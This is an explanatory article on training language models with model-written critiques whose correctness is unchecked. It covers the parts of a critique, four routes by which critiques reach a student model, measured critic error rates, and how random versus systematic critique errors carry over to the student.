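# Training on model-written critiques whose correctness nobody has checked

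## What is a model-written critique, and how does a model learn from it?

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After a model learns from a large body of general text, its developers train it further to follow instructions, reason well and behave as they want. The material for this further training includes critiques.

A critique is a text that judges a given answer. It usually names an error, explains why it is an error and proposes a fix. The model that writes the critiques is the teacher and the model that trains on them is the student, though one model can be both. A critique corpus is a collection of questions, answers and critiques used as training data. *RL4F* (2023), an early work on models that write critiques, describes critiquing as a function that takes a question x and an answer y and returns a critique c. The function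 does not guarantee that c is correct, and developers often train the student on critiques that nobody has checked.

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) assembled a typical corpus for *Critique Fine-Tuning*. They took 50,000 questions with answers of doubtful quality, most of them from educational and quiz websites. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to explain briefly whether each answer was correct and to end with "right" or "wrong". One answer about cell division included the claim that mitosis produces eggs and sperm. GPT-4o correctly accepted the passages on growth and tissue repair, pointed out that eggs and sperm come from meiosis, and concluded "wrong".

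Developers use models for this work mainly because they are cheaper. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people labelled 5,000 TikTok comments as hate speech or not for $416, about eight cents each, while GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 for $28, about a tenth of a cent each. A critique takes a person much longer than a label, so human critiques stay scarce. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 60,000 comparisons between pairs of answers in *EnGRICH*, but only 12,000 came with a human critique.

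Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that a pass-or-fail reward gives the student a single bit per attempt, while a full demonstration requires someone to write out the solution. A critique can provide more information than a pass-or-fail reward by locating an error or suggesting a fix, without including a complete worked answer.

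Another reason to use models as critics is that people do some of this work poorly, such as finding the bug in a long program. The critic in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), a model related to GPT-4, quotes passages from an answer and comments on the problem in each. But people who need a model's help to see the errors are also poorly placed to check its comments.

### One wrong answer, five critiques

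Take the problem 3(x − 2) = 12 and this answer:

3x − 2 = 12
3x = 14
x = 14/3

The mistake is in the first line. The 3 should multiply both terms in the bracket, which gives 3x − 6 = 12, then 3x = 18 and x = 6. The later steps are correct algebra on the wrong equation. The table below has four critiques a teacher might write about this answer, and a fifth about the correct solution.

| Name | Text of the critique | Verdict | Location | Reason | Repair |
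|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | "Wrong. In the first line the 3 has to multiply the −2 as well. It should be 3x − 6 = 12, so x = 6." | true | true | true | true |
| Approving | "Correct. Opening the bracket gives 3x − 2 = 12, and the rest follows." | false | missing | missing | missing |
| Misplaced | "Wrong. The equation 3x = 14 is right, but the final division is not. Divide 14 by 3 again." | true | false | false | false |
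| Bad repair | "Wrong. In the first line the 3 has to multiply the −2 as well. It should be 3x + 6 = 12, so x = 2." | true | true | true | false |
| False flag (on the correct solution) | "Wrong. The 3 belongs to the x alone, so the first line should be 3x − 2 = 12." | false | false | false | false |

So four parts of a critique can each be true or false independently of the others. The verdict is the judgement that the answer is right or wrong. The location is the step where the critique places the error, the reason is the explanation of why that step fails, and the repair is the proposed correction. The Approving critique contains a missed error, which is a real error it doesn't mention. The Misplaced one is a wrong-reason critique, meaning that its verdict is right but its explanation is wrong. The False flag claims an error where none exists, and here it also recommends the same mistake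 that made the original answer wrong.

Anyone who knows that x = 6 can quickly check all five verdicts. Checking the location and reason takes more work, because someone has to read the steps. Researchers often use a coarser division. *Critique-RL* (2025), for example, groups location, reason and repair under the helpfulness of a critic's feedback, and treats the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones separately.

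The finer division is useful because a real critique can give the right reason for an error but a useless location. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) gave the small open model Qwen3-1.7B the correct solution to a problem in complex analysis and had it criticise its own wrong answer. The critique correctly gave the value in question as 1, not 0. But it located the error by quoting the final answer and a line of the model's instructions, neither of which is a step in the derivation.

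Wang and colleagues print a stranger case from their own corpus, a problem that asks for the roots of 43x²/5 + 5x + 28/5. GPT-4o, the teacher, approved a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues present its critique as a missed error and give their own correction, (−25 ± 5i√213)/86. They are right that the answer is wrong, but they locate the error later than the first mistake, and their correction is also wrong. It uses 238 for the term 4ac in the quadratic formula, a value carried over from the original answer. The true value is 192.64, which gives the roots (−25 ± i√4191)/86.

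### How a model learns from text

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest form of this training. Developers show the model a context and a target text z, and adjust the model's parameters to make each token of the target more probable. The quantity to minimise is

−Σₜ log P(zₜ | context, z₁…zₜ₋₁).

A target token adds 3.9 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.02, and 0.1 if the model gave it a probability of 0.9. The loss doesn't measure whether the critique is correct. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says supervised fine-tuning teaches formatting and lays the base for following instructions.

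In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model. It can train on the teacher's texts, which is supervised fine-tuning, or it can learn to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. The mismatch between the two models' probabilities, p and q, is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when they agree. Distillation is on-policy when the teacher computes its probabilities on answers the student has just written.

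Reinforcement learning needs no target text. The student writes several answers to a question, some procedure gives each a reward r, and training makes the better answers more likely. In the common group-based version, each answer's tokens receive the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average r) / (standard deviation of r).

Suppose one of four attempts reaches x = 6 and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The good attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. If all four fail, every weight is zero and the student learns nothing. Critiques are attractive largely because the student can still learn from them when every attempt fails.

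### Four routes from the critique to the student

*Route (a): the student learns to write the critique.* This is the method of Wang and colleagues. Question and answer form the context, the critique is the target, and training maximises

log P(c | x, y).

In use, the student answers questions directly and writes no critique. Practice in finding errors is meant to make it better at solving problems, and Wang and colleagues report that it does. Song and colleagues add the same objective to reinforcement learning as a side task. They argue that a student that solves a problem once in a thousand tries needs about a thousand attempts before the reward has anything to reinforce, whereas it gets a critique after every failure.

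This route trains the student to reproduce the critique word for word, including any false sentences. The student learns from the Approving critique to put a high probability on "Correct" after reading 3x − 2 = 12. In the Misplaced critique, one word gives a true verdict on the answer, but most of the other words push the student towards a false diagnosis, and each of them has its own term in the sum.

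*Route (b): the student learns to write the revised answer.* Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, proceed as follows:

1. The student writes a first answer y to the question x.
2. The teacher writes a critique c of that answer.
3. The teacher writes a revised answer ŷ, with x, y and c in view.
4. The student trains to maximise log P(ŷ | x, y, c).

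After training, the student receives only the question. The critique is part of the context, so the student is never trained to write it, and a false claim in the critique can reach the student only through the revised answer. If the teacher follows the Bad repair, then 3x + 6 = 12 and x = 2 become the target, and the student learns them like any other target. After an Approving critique, the target may well remain x = 14/3. If the teacher ignores the Misplaced critique and solves the problem afresh, the student gets a good target. But this pairs a false comment with a correct solution, which could plausibly teach the student to give comments less weight.

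Song and colleagues use a variant in which the student learns to produce the revised answer from the question alone. They weight each revision by its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. A revision ending in x = 2 gets zero reward, so its weight is zero or negative and training does not reinforce it. This protection depends on the reward being lower for x = 2 than for x = 6.

*Route (c): the teacher sees the critique and the student does not.* Here the teacher scores an answer that already exists, token by token. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use one model in both roles. The student answers the question. The same model then goes over that answer with feedback in its context, and computes how probable it now finds each token. Training minimises

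Σₜ KL( P(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ P(· | x, c, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ),

changing only the student's side, on the left. Their feedback came largely from running code, but a critique can take its place. It can come from an outside model or from the student: *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) covers both, with GPT-5 mini as the outside writer.

In the algebra example, suppose the student gave the token "2" a probability of 0.7 after "3x −". With the Sound critique in its context, the teacher might give that token 0.1. The log-ratio, log(0.1/0.7), is about −1.9, a strong push away from the token. With the Misplaced critique instead, the teacher's probabilities might hardly change at that point, and the push would fall on the last line, where the student divided correctly.

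On this route, the student is therefore never trained to reproduce the words of a false critique. The critique affects training only by shifting the teacher's probabilities, which it can do whether or not it is true. In an example from Hübotter and colleagues, a question asks for a function returning "all numbers from 1 to n", the student's code includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The feedback shifts the teacher's probabilities against the code, even though the code was right on a plain reading of the question.

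Maniparambil and colleagues tested how the parts of a critique affect the teacher's probabilities. They gave GPT-5.2 the correct solution, had it write each critique as a verbatim quote plus a reason, and then removed one or the other. The quote mostly determined where in the answer the probabilities shifted, and the reason mostly determined whether they shifted away from the mistake. On logic puzzles, removing the reason reduced this corrective shift from 0.62 to 0.16, measured against the normal variation in sound passages. A false location and a false reason should therefore do different kinds of damage, although the experiment only removed parts and did not test false ones.

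The nearest direct comparison between training a student to imitate a falsehood and showing the falsehood only to its teacher uses solutions rather than critiques. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) uses correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems, all written by a larger model. Some students imitated the solutions, while others learned from a teacher that had a solution in its context. For image-based mathematics problems that the larger model could solve and the untrained student could not, imitation gained 5.3 percentage points with correct solutions and 2.1 with incorrect ones. When only the teacher saw the solutions, the gains were 11.8 and 11.1 points.

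That is a large difference in favour of route (c), with two reservations. First, the imitation result reversed on text-only mathematics, with correct solutions lowering the average score by 5.65 points and incorrect ones raising it by 0.56, so something besides correctness affected the scores. Second, the incorrect solutions were probably nearly correct, since the larger model could solve every one of these problems at least once. A nearly correct solution pulls the teacher in much the same direction as a correct one, but a critique that sends the teacher to the wrong line may not.

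*Route (d) turns the critique into a score.* A rule converts the critic's critique c into a number r = s(x, y, c), which serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. In one method that the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes, the reward is the probability the critic gives to "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. In *MM-RLHF* (2025), a separate part of the network computes the score from the question, answer and critique together. In *Text2Grad* (2025), the critic also marks parts of the answer as good or bad, so that different tokens can receive different rewards.

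With a single score for the whole answer, the student gets little beyond the verdict. The Approving critique rewards x = 14/3 and strengthens every line that led to it. The Misplaced critique correctly gives the answer a low score, and its false explanation never reaches the student. When the critic marks stretches of the answer instead, where it places the error also matters. A critic that makes the Misplaced mistake would penalise the sound division and could reward the faulty first line.

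The false explanation can still do harm when the critic itself is trained. Critics on this route are often generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers and then name the better one. The usual training rewards them when their choice matches a human's, which a guess would do half the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, give an example about the causes of the French Revolution. The critic called both answers factually correct and preferred one for its structure, while the human preferred the same answer because the other contained historical errors. Because the choices matched, the critic would receive its full reward, and training would reinforce the false sentence along with the rest of the critique. To address this, Li and colleagues add a bonus to the reward for a correct choice, proportional to how well the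 critique covers the points a human critic would be expected to raise.

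## How often are model-written critiques wrong?

Wang and colleagues checked a small part of their own corpus by hand, reading 50 of GPT-4o's critiques, and found inaccuracies in roughly 20%. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anything from a tenth to a third. Their examples of inaccuracies are misjudging a correct step, missing an error and explaining something imprecisely, but they don't report how often each occurred.

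They print two of the inaccurate critiques. One is the approval of the wrong roots described above, and the other rejects a good answer to a question about spheres in many dimensions. Two points chosen at random on the surface of such a sphere almost always lie at nearly a right angle to each other, seen from the centre. Someone had tried to refute this by placing an arc of random length on the sphere, since the ends of such an arc need not be near a right angle apart. The task was to explain what is wrong with this refutation. The answer correctly explained that the original claim is about points chosen independently and uniformly, and that the arc method doesn't choose them that way. GPT-4o called this "on the right track", made the same point in its own words, and then judged the answer "wrong".

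Wang and colleagues call the critique overly harsh. Nearly every sentence in it is true, but its verdict is false. The Misplaced critique in the algebra example is the reverse.

The answer about spheres does contain an error, though. In a side remark, it describes Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about random chords of a circle, as a question about chords longer than half the radius. The paradox is about chords longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The error doesn't affect the argument, but neither GPT-4o nor Wang and colleagues noticed it. They also overlooked the first mistake in the solution in the other printed case. Auditors who overlook errors will tend to pass some critiques they should have failed, so the real rate may well be above 20%.

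Across the whole corpus, GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers correct and rejected about 44%. Wang and colleagues say that over 50% of the same answers were wrong. If both figures are right, missed errors also outnumber false flags here, by more than six per hundred critiques. This is only a rough check, because Wang and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at the 50%.

### Critics of early 2026

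Much larger counts are available for tasks where a program can check whether an answer is correct. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one copy of a model write an answer and another copy critique it. The critic said whether it agreed with the answer and argued its case. Some of the tasks were programming contest problems, where an answer counted as correct if it passed a set of hidden tests. The others were ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and then has to produce a new grid exactly.

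The table gives the critics' error rates, calculated from the shares Elasky and colleagues report. Only false verdicts count as errors here.

| Critic | Material | Answers | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers flagged | False verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | grid puzzles | 120 | 22% | 1% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | grid puzzles | 119 | 51% | 3% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | programming | 976 | 27% | 5% | 11% |
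| gpt-oss-120B | programming | 982 | 53% | 4% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | programming | 988 | 37% | 16% | 24% |

All five critics were much more likely to approve a wrong answer than to reject a correct one. Two of them approved more than half of the wrong answers they saw.

Some of this leniency may come from the set-up. Each critic was judging the work of a copy of itself, which is likely to share its misconceptions. The instructions for the programming problems also told the critic to agree if the solution was reasonable, and warned that it would lose by objecting to a solution the judge accepted. The tasks were among the hardest that Elasky and colleagues could find with reliable answers. There were also few grid puzzles, so the 51% for Claude Opus 4.6 is 24 wrong answers out of 47. The table describes critics of early 2026. Newer models have since overtaken all of them, and the best current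 ones may be better critics.

### Earlier measurements

Older studies give figures that look quite different. In *Digital Socrates*, Gu, Tafjord and Clark (2023) had GPT-4 criticise other models' explanations of their answers to multiple-choice questions on science and common sense. The critic had to name the most significant flaw, if there was one, and suggest how to fix it. Crowdworkers then rated the critiques for 270 questions on a scale from 0 to 3, and 92% received a 2 or a 3.

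This test was easier than Wang and colleagues', which may be why the result looks much better. A rating of 2 meant that the critique was mostly good but could be improved. The critic was also given the correct option, so it didn't have to solve the question. It only had to name the main flaw, so it wasn't penalized for leaving out others.

The same 270 critiques did worse on another test by Gu and colleagues, who sorted flaws into eight categories, such as incorrect information or a missing fact. In 81% of cases, GPT-4's category was among those the crowdworkers had chosen. The ranking of the critics also depends on the test. Two much smaller critics that Gu and colleagues had trained received fewer good ratings than GPT-4 (82% and 75%) but matched the crowdworkers' categories slightly more often (84% each).

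Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CRITICEVAL*, needed trustworthy critiques as a standard for testing other models. GPT-4 drafted them for nine kinds of task, including translation, summaries, conversation, mathematics and programming. Human annotators reviewed the drafts and revised 25% of its comments on single answers, 35% of its comparisons between two answers and 48% of its corrected answers.

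A revision rate only approximates an error rate, because annotators may also revise drafts that are correct but incomplete or unclear. Drafts they left unchanged may still contain errors. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's drafts influenced the annotators on open-ended tasks, where it is easy to accept a reasonable-looking comment. GPT-4 also had the correct answers for mathematics and programming tasks, because responses to those tasks had proved so hard to criticise. A teacher model without the correct answers would probably have needed more corrections.

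### Why the figures don't fit on one scale

These numbers can't meaningfully be averaged or read as a rise from 8% bad critiques in 2023 to 20% in 2025, because the studies used different standards and only some of the critics had the answer key. Wang and colleagues counted imprecise explanations as inaccuracies, Gu and colleagues passed critiques that needed improvement, and Elasky and colleagues ignored the explanation altogether.

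There is a further problem that would remain even if everyone used the same definition. The share of false verdicts depends on how many of the answers are wrong to begin with. If w is the share of wrong answers, m the share of those that the critic approves, and f the share of correct answers that it flags, then

false verdicts = w·m + (1 − w)·f.

On the grid puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted about 51% of wrong answers and rejected about 3% of correct ones. At those rates, about 8% of its verdicts would be false if 10% of the answers were wrong, and 46% would be false if 90% were wrong, even though the critic would be equally good in both cases. Developers who mostly collect failed attempts, because those are the ones that need criticism, should therefore expect a higher error rate than an audit on mixed material suggests.

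In practice m and f would change too, since better answers tend to contain subtler errors. Lan and colleagues had annotators classify the errors in answers of low, medium and high quality. Only 9% of the errors in the low-quality answers were subtle, compared with 48% in the high-quality ones. Models' comments on the high-quality answers were also somewhat worse, averaging 4.7 out of 10, compared with 5.1 for comments on the low-quality ones. An error rate measured on a weak student's answers may therefore be too low for a stronger student.

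Finally, the answer key can be wrong. Elasky and colleagues reviewed BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 programming tasks, mostly with the help of language models, and found a flaw in the instructions or tests of 57%. One task asked for a series covering a range of days, including both ends, so 1 to 10 January should give ten values, but the test expected nine. A critic that approved a correct ten-value program would be scored as having missed an error. The programming results in the table come from a different collection with better tests.

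### Precision and recall

A single percentage also doesn't distinguish between whether a critique's claims are true and whether the critique is complete. Researchers measure these separately, using precision and recall from information retrieval.

- Precision is the share of the critique's claims that are true.
- Recall is the share of the points in a complete critique that this one makes.

In the algebra example, the Misplaced critique makes four claims: the answer is wrong, the equation 3x = 14 is right, the final division is wrong, and dividing again will fix it. Only the first is true, so its precision is 1/4. The Sound critique makes four points: the answer is wrong, the 3 must multiply the −2, the line should be 3x − 6 = 12, and x = 6. The Misplaced critique makes only the first of these, so its recall is also 1/4. A critique consisting only of the word "Wrong" would have a precision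 of 1 because it contains no false claims, but its recall would still be 1/4 and it would be of little use.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, automated this count under the name MetaCritique. (A judgement of whether a critique is itself correct is called a meta-critique.) The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 writes its own answer to the question and its own critique of the answer under review. These serve as references.
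2. GPT-4 splits the critique being tested, and the reference critique, into the smallest claims that make sense alone.
3. For precision, GPT-4 judges whether each claim in the tested critique is true. For recall, it judges whether the tested critique contains or implies each claim in the reference critique.

When Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with human labels, about 88% of them agreed on precision and 86% on recall. A person who hadn't taken part in the labelling did about equally well. The resulting scores were as follows:

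| Writer of the critiques | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 83% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 64% |
| Auto-J (open model) | 76% | 71% |
| UltraCM (open model) | 74% | 67% |
| SelFee (open model) | 70% | 51% |

Every writer had higher precision than recall. These models are all old, so their scores are weak evidence about a current teacher. But the recall scores also have a problem that newer models don't solve.

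Checking a critique's precision requires examining only the claims it makes. Checking its recall requires a list of everything wrong with the answer, which GPT-4 supplies in MetaCritique. If GPT-4 missed an error, a critic's recall is the same whether or not it finds that error. If GPT-4 padded the list with trivial points, leaving them out lowers a critic's recall. This may partly explain why humans scored so low. In the dataset Sun and colleagues built to test the method, human critiques contained 3.3 claims on average, while GPT-4's reference critiques contained 7.0.

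Having people write the list may not solve the problem. In a trial, Lan and colleagues found that annotators who wrote critiques from scratch sometimes missed obvious or even severe problems, so the researchers started from GPT-4's drafts instead. For creative work, a complete list may not exist, because two good editors can make entirely different suggestions about the same story. Sun and colleagues accept that their recall measure is unsuitable for such work.

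An example from Lan and colleagues shows how easily a judge can overlook the flaws that a critique misses. A user asks for a recipe for koldskål, a sweet Danish dish made with buttermilk. The model's answer lists ingredients such as chopped onion, carrot, celery and cabbage, repeats itself and gives no instructions. The critique under test reads, in full, "The recipe for Koldskål is not provided." This is true, but it doesn't mention the wrong ingredients or the repetition. GPT-4 gave the critique an 8 on a scale of 1 to 10. When GPT-4 also had a human-reviewed critique that described all three problems, it gave the same sentence a 2.

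Lan and colleagues found a similar problem across a larger set of critiques. When they took the reference critiques away, the correlation between GPT-4's grades and human grades fell from 0.66 to 0.47.

A corpus of critiques can look accurate to someone who reads only the ones that report an error. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 25 of the 119 grid-puzzle answers, and 23 of those were wrong, so its rejections had a precision of 92%. But 47 answers were wrong in total, and it approved the other 24, so its recall was only 49%. A reader can find those 24 only by solving the puzzles or looking up the solutions, and an approval contains no particular claim to be suspicious of.

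### Kinds of error and where they occur

Missing an error seems to be the most common fault in model-written critiques. Lan and colleagues had annotators sort the faults in critiques from the models they tested. In critiques of single answers, the most common faults were overlooked errors and missing or poor suggestions. Elasky and colleagues found more missed errors than false flags for all five critics, though the difference was small for the smallest critic.

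Claude Opus labelled the transcripts to identify how the critics came to miss errors. In 85% to 100% of the reviewed cases where a critic approved a wrong answer, it had adopted the answer's interpretation of the problem and checked the work against that. No human checked these labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain. If an answer was based on a misread puzzle rule, for instance, the critic confirmed that the grid followed the misread rule. Similarly, in a pilot experiment on mathematics, a critic called a derivation "logically sound" and its arithmetic verified, but the final answer of 300 was wrong because the solution relied on a wrong interpretation of the question.

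*False flags* depend more on the task. Critics rejected a correct answer in 0.8% to 1.7% of all cases on the grid puzzles and 3.0% to 10.7% on the programming problems. On one programming problem, Qwen3.5-122B traced a correct program by hand but left out the step that lowers a counter at the end of each pass, so it concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. When the other copy pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace.

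Elasky and colleagues think the difference comes from how easy it is to make a false objection plausible. A puzzle comes with several worked examples, and an invented rule will usually clash with one of them, but an invented trace of a program looks convincing to anyone who doesn't run the program. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment can't establish it because no model did both kinds of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 may be more careful critics than the three open models that did the programming tasks.

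False flags still occurred on the puzzles, in one case even though Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out the correct rule and predicted a row identical to the one in the answer. The model then misread the answer, claimed that a cell containing a 6 contained a 7, and rejected the grid because no 7 appears in the examples.

*Wrong repairs* are harder to count separately, because studies usually measure the corrected answer and not the advice. GPT-4's corrections had a revision rate of 48%, nearly twice the rate for its comments, which suggests that fixing an answer is harder than finding fault with it. Lan and colleagues also tested whether critiques helped other models, dating from 2023 and early 2024, reach better solutions in mathematics and programming. The models corrected 44% of the answers with a human-reviewed critique, 13% with a critique they had written themselves, and 14% with no critique,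 so their own critiques did not help on average.

That fits a more general difference between subjects. With the human-reviewed critiques fixed at 8 out of 10, the models' critiques averaged 4.9 on translation, conversation, question answering, summaries and harmful requests, but only 3.2 on mathematics and programming. Part of the gap may come from the judging, because judges can catch a false critique of a calculation more easily than a false critique of an essay. The scores therefore don't show that critiques of essays or conversations are more reliable in an absolute sense.

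Some critiques are too vague to be clearly true or false. One answer in Lan and colleagues' collection gives "In the Mood" as an example of 1920s music, though Glenn Miller recorded it in 1939. Qwen-72B-Chat, an open model, accepted both of the answer's examples as 1920s music and suggested adding more context about the songs. That suggestion is harmless and would suit almost any answer. A claim-by-claim count could well score it as true, which would raise the critique's precision even though the critique misses the error.

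The figures give the least information about *wrong-reason critiques*, because Elasky and colleagues count them as correct in their verdict scores and Wang and colleagues don't list them separately in their audit. In one programming problem, gpt-oss-120B rightly rejected a program and named the input on which it fails, but said the program would print 0 for that input, when it prints 4. In the mathematics pilot, a critic approved a solution whose final answer was correct, but accepted the central step of the argument without checking it. Both verdicts match the answer key, so scoring by verdict misses these errors. The last column of the table of 2026 critics is therefore a lower limit on the share of critiques that contain a false or unsupported statement, and nobody in these studies counted how much higher the true share is.

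## Which errors does a student copy, and which average out?

How many errors the student repeats depends on how consistently the teacher makes them, as well as on the number of false critiques in the corpus. If the teacher usually notices a kind of mistake, the student sees several correct critiques for each false one, but if the teacher always misses it, the student sees only false critiques of it.

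Errors in the critiques are random if no feature of the question or answer predicts them, and systematic if they recur on a recognisable kind of question or answer.

### What the fine-tuning loss rewards

Suppose a teacher criticises the same answer many times. Let p(c) be the probability that it writes critique c, and q(c) the probability that the student gives to the same text. The average loss in supervised fine-tuning is

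−Σ p(c) log q(c).

Since log q(c) equals log p(c) − log [p(c)/q(c)], the loss splits into two parts:

−Σ p(c) log p(c) + Σ p(c) log [p(c)/q(c)] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

H(p) is the teacher's entropy, which measures how much its critiques vary and doesn't depend on the student. The rest of the loss is the divergence between teacher and student, which is zero only when the student's distribution q equals the teacher's distribution p. A student with enough data and capacity therefore reproduces the teacher's whole distribution of critiques, including the false ones, in the same proportions.

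Training penalises a student for being more accurate than its teacher. If the teacher flags a certain mistake 70% of the time, a student that flags it with probability 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61. A student that flags it with probability 0.99 is right more often but has an average loss of 1.39.

The student can still do better than its teacher, depending on its temperature, the setting that controls how it picks its outputs. At temperature 1 it samples from the distribution it has learned, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable next token. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that a student sampling at temperature 1 can't score higher on average than the best of the experts it learned from, even with unlimited data. At low temperature it can, because choosing the most probable output works like a majority vote. Their chess models learned from games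 between players rated at most 1000 or 1300, and played at around 1500 when the temperature was near 0. A model that learned from players rated up to 1500 didn't improve on them, which Zhang and colleagues think is because those players' moves varied less.

### Two teachers with the same error rate

In an invented example, a corpus contains 1,000 wrong answers, each with one sign slip. In 300 of them the slip involves a negative coefficient, such as expanding −2(x − 3) as −2x − 6. Teacher A misses 30% of all slips at random. Teacher B misses every slip that involves a negative coefficient and catches all the others. Both teachers miss about 300 slips, so an audit of error rates alone would rate them equal.

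The table shows what their students do with 1,000 new answers of the same kinds, if each student has learned its teacher's distribution exactly.

| Student of | Probability of flagging, other slips | Probability of flagging, negative coefficients | Slips flagged when sampling | Slips flagged when choosing the most probable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 0.7 | 0.7 | about 700 | 1,000 |
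| Teacher B | 1 | 0 | 700 | 700 |

A's student is better than A if it always picks its most likely output instead of sampling. Changing the sampling temperature doesn't help B's student, because it has learned that answers with this slip are correct.

Real critics seem to make both kinds of error. The critics that Elasky and colleagues studied missed errors mostly because they adopted the answer's misreading of the problem. A critic that adopts a misreading once will probably do so again on similar problems, so these errors look more like B's. Claude Opus 4.6's misreading of a 6 as a 7 in a grid looks more like one of A's.

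### How much random error a student can tolerate

A's student picks the right verdict because that verdict has a probability of 0.7 and the wrong one 0.3. In general, a student that picks the most probable output will be correct if the correct output is more probable than each wrong one for every kind of answer the student can distinguish. B is right 70% of the time on average, but on negative coefficients its right verdict is not more probable than the wrong one.

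The correct output doesn't need a majority. Suppose there are K possible outputs, and the teacher errs with probability e, spreading its errors evenly over the K − 1 wrong ones. The correct output stays ahead if

1 − e > e/(K − 1), which means e < (K − 1)/K.

In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) studied labeling errors that are spread evenly among the wrong labels. They proved that a broad class of neural networks, with no special protection against these errors, still reaches the best possible accuracy as the data grow, provided the error rate is below 50% when there are two possible labels or 90% when there are ten.

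In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained a network on images of handwritten digits whose correct label was only slightly more common than any wrong one. They added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. About a tenth of random labels are right by chance, so each digit had roughly 11 correct labels for every 10 of any particular wrong one. The network still recognised over 90% of new digits. In another test, where some wrong labels were more common than others, accuracy barely fell until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one.

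In these experiments, the wrong labels depended at most on which digit the image showed, never on how someone had drawn it. Errors that do depend on such details are harder to overcome. *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (2023) describes earlier tests on BERT, a language model widely used for sorting texts. BERT coped well with random errors, but the usual remedies for noisy labels didn't raise its best performance when the errors depended on features of the text.

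### From verdicts to reasons

A verdict has two possible values, but a teacher can give many different wrong reasons for it, and this variety can help the student. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a teacher always calls a wrong answer wrong but explains the mistake correctly only 40% of the time. If the other critiques give six different false reasons, each 10% of the time, the correct reason is still the most probable. If they all identify the same correct line as the mistake, the verdicts are unchanged, but that false reason has a probability of 60% and the student will give it more often than the correct one.

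In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues tested the case where errors are scattered. They simulated 100 experts on a fictional world. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest in their own way. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on paragraphs by these experts. The model completed over 80% of the facts correctly when it always chose the most probable token, but when it sampled at temperature 1, it did about as well as a single expert. Abreu and colleagues point out that real people often share misconceptions, so their errors are rarely this independent.

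*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) directly compares scattered and converging errors. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one corpus, while in the other a single false rule produced all the errors on a given type of problem. The largest models in this experiment, with 86 million parameters, solved 52.8% of test problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on the false rules.

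Some of that advantage may arise because the wrong answers divide their probability among themselves. To control for this, Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of every wrong solution that the error generator could produce. A model that only copied the frequencies in its corpus would give the correct solution 50% of the combined probability. The 86-million-parameter models gave it 59.0% with random errors and 48.8% with the false rules, or 49.3% when the solutions were equally long. So they gave the correct solution slightly more probability than the loss alone predicts, but only when the errors were random. Smaller models did not do this on this corpus.

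In a further test, with models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, the errors varied but followed a pattern that the model could learn from a single digit of the problem. The correct solution's share fell to between 43% and 45%. It was still more probable than the specific wrong solution that matched the pattern, and Krestnikov couldn't tell whether the models had moved towards the false answers or had just become less sure of the correct one. But with one false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution, the correct solution kept a share of 55.6%. Krestnikov withdrew an earlier explanation based on the false rule's complexity, so it isn't clear which properties of a rule make models absorb it.

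Critiques can express the same reason in different words, so the teacher's most common reason may not appear in its most common text. Suppose the teacher words the correct reason in four ways, each 10% of the time, and gives a false reason in one stock phrase 20% of the time. The correct reason is twice as common, but the most probable single text is the false one. Which reason the student writes may depend on whether the four correct versions begin with the same words.

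### Small corpora and memorised errors

Random errors average out only if there are enough examples. If A's corpus contains 25 critiques of answers with a given kind of slip, the chance that A missed the slip in most of them is about 2%. With only five critiques it is 16%. If A did miss most of them, a student that follows the majority would learn a blind spot that A doesn't have. Many corpora contain only one critique of each answer, so random errors can cancel only across answers that the student treats as alike, and there may be very few of these for rare kinds of mistake.

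More random error also requires more correct data. Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy on digits when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

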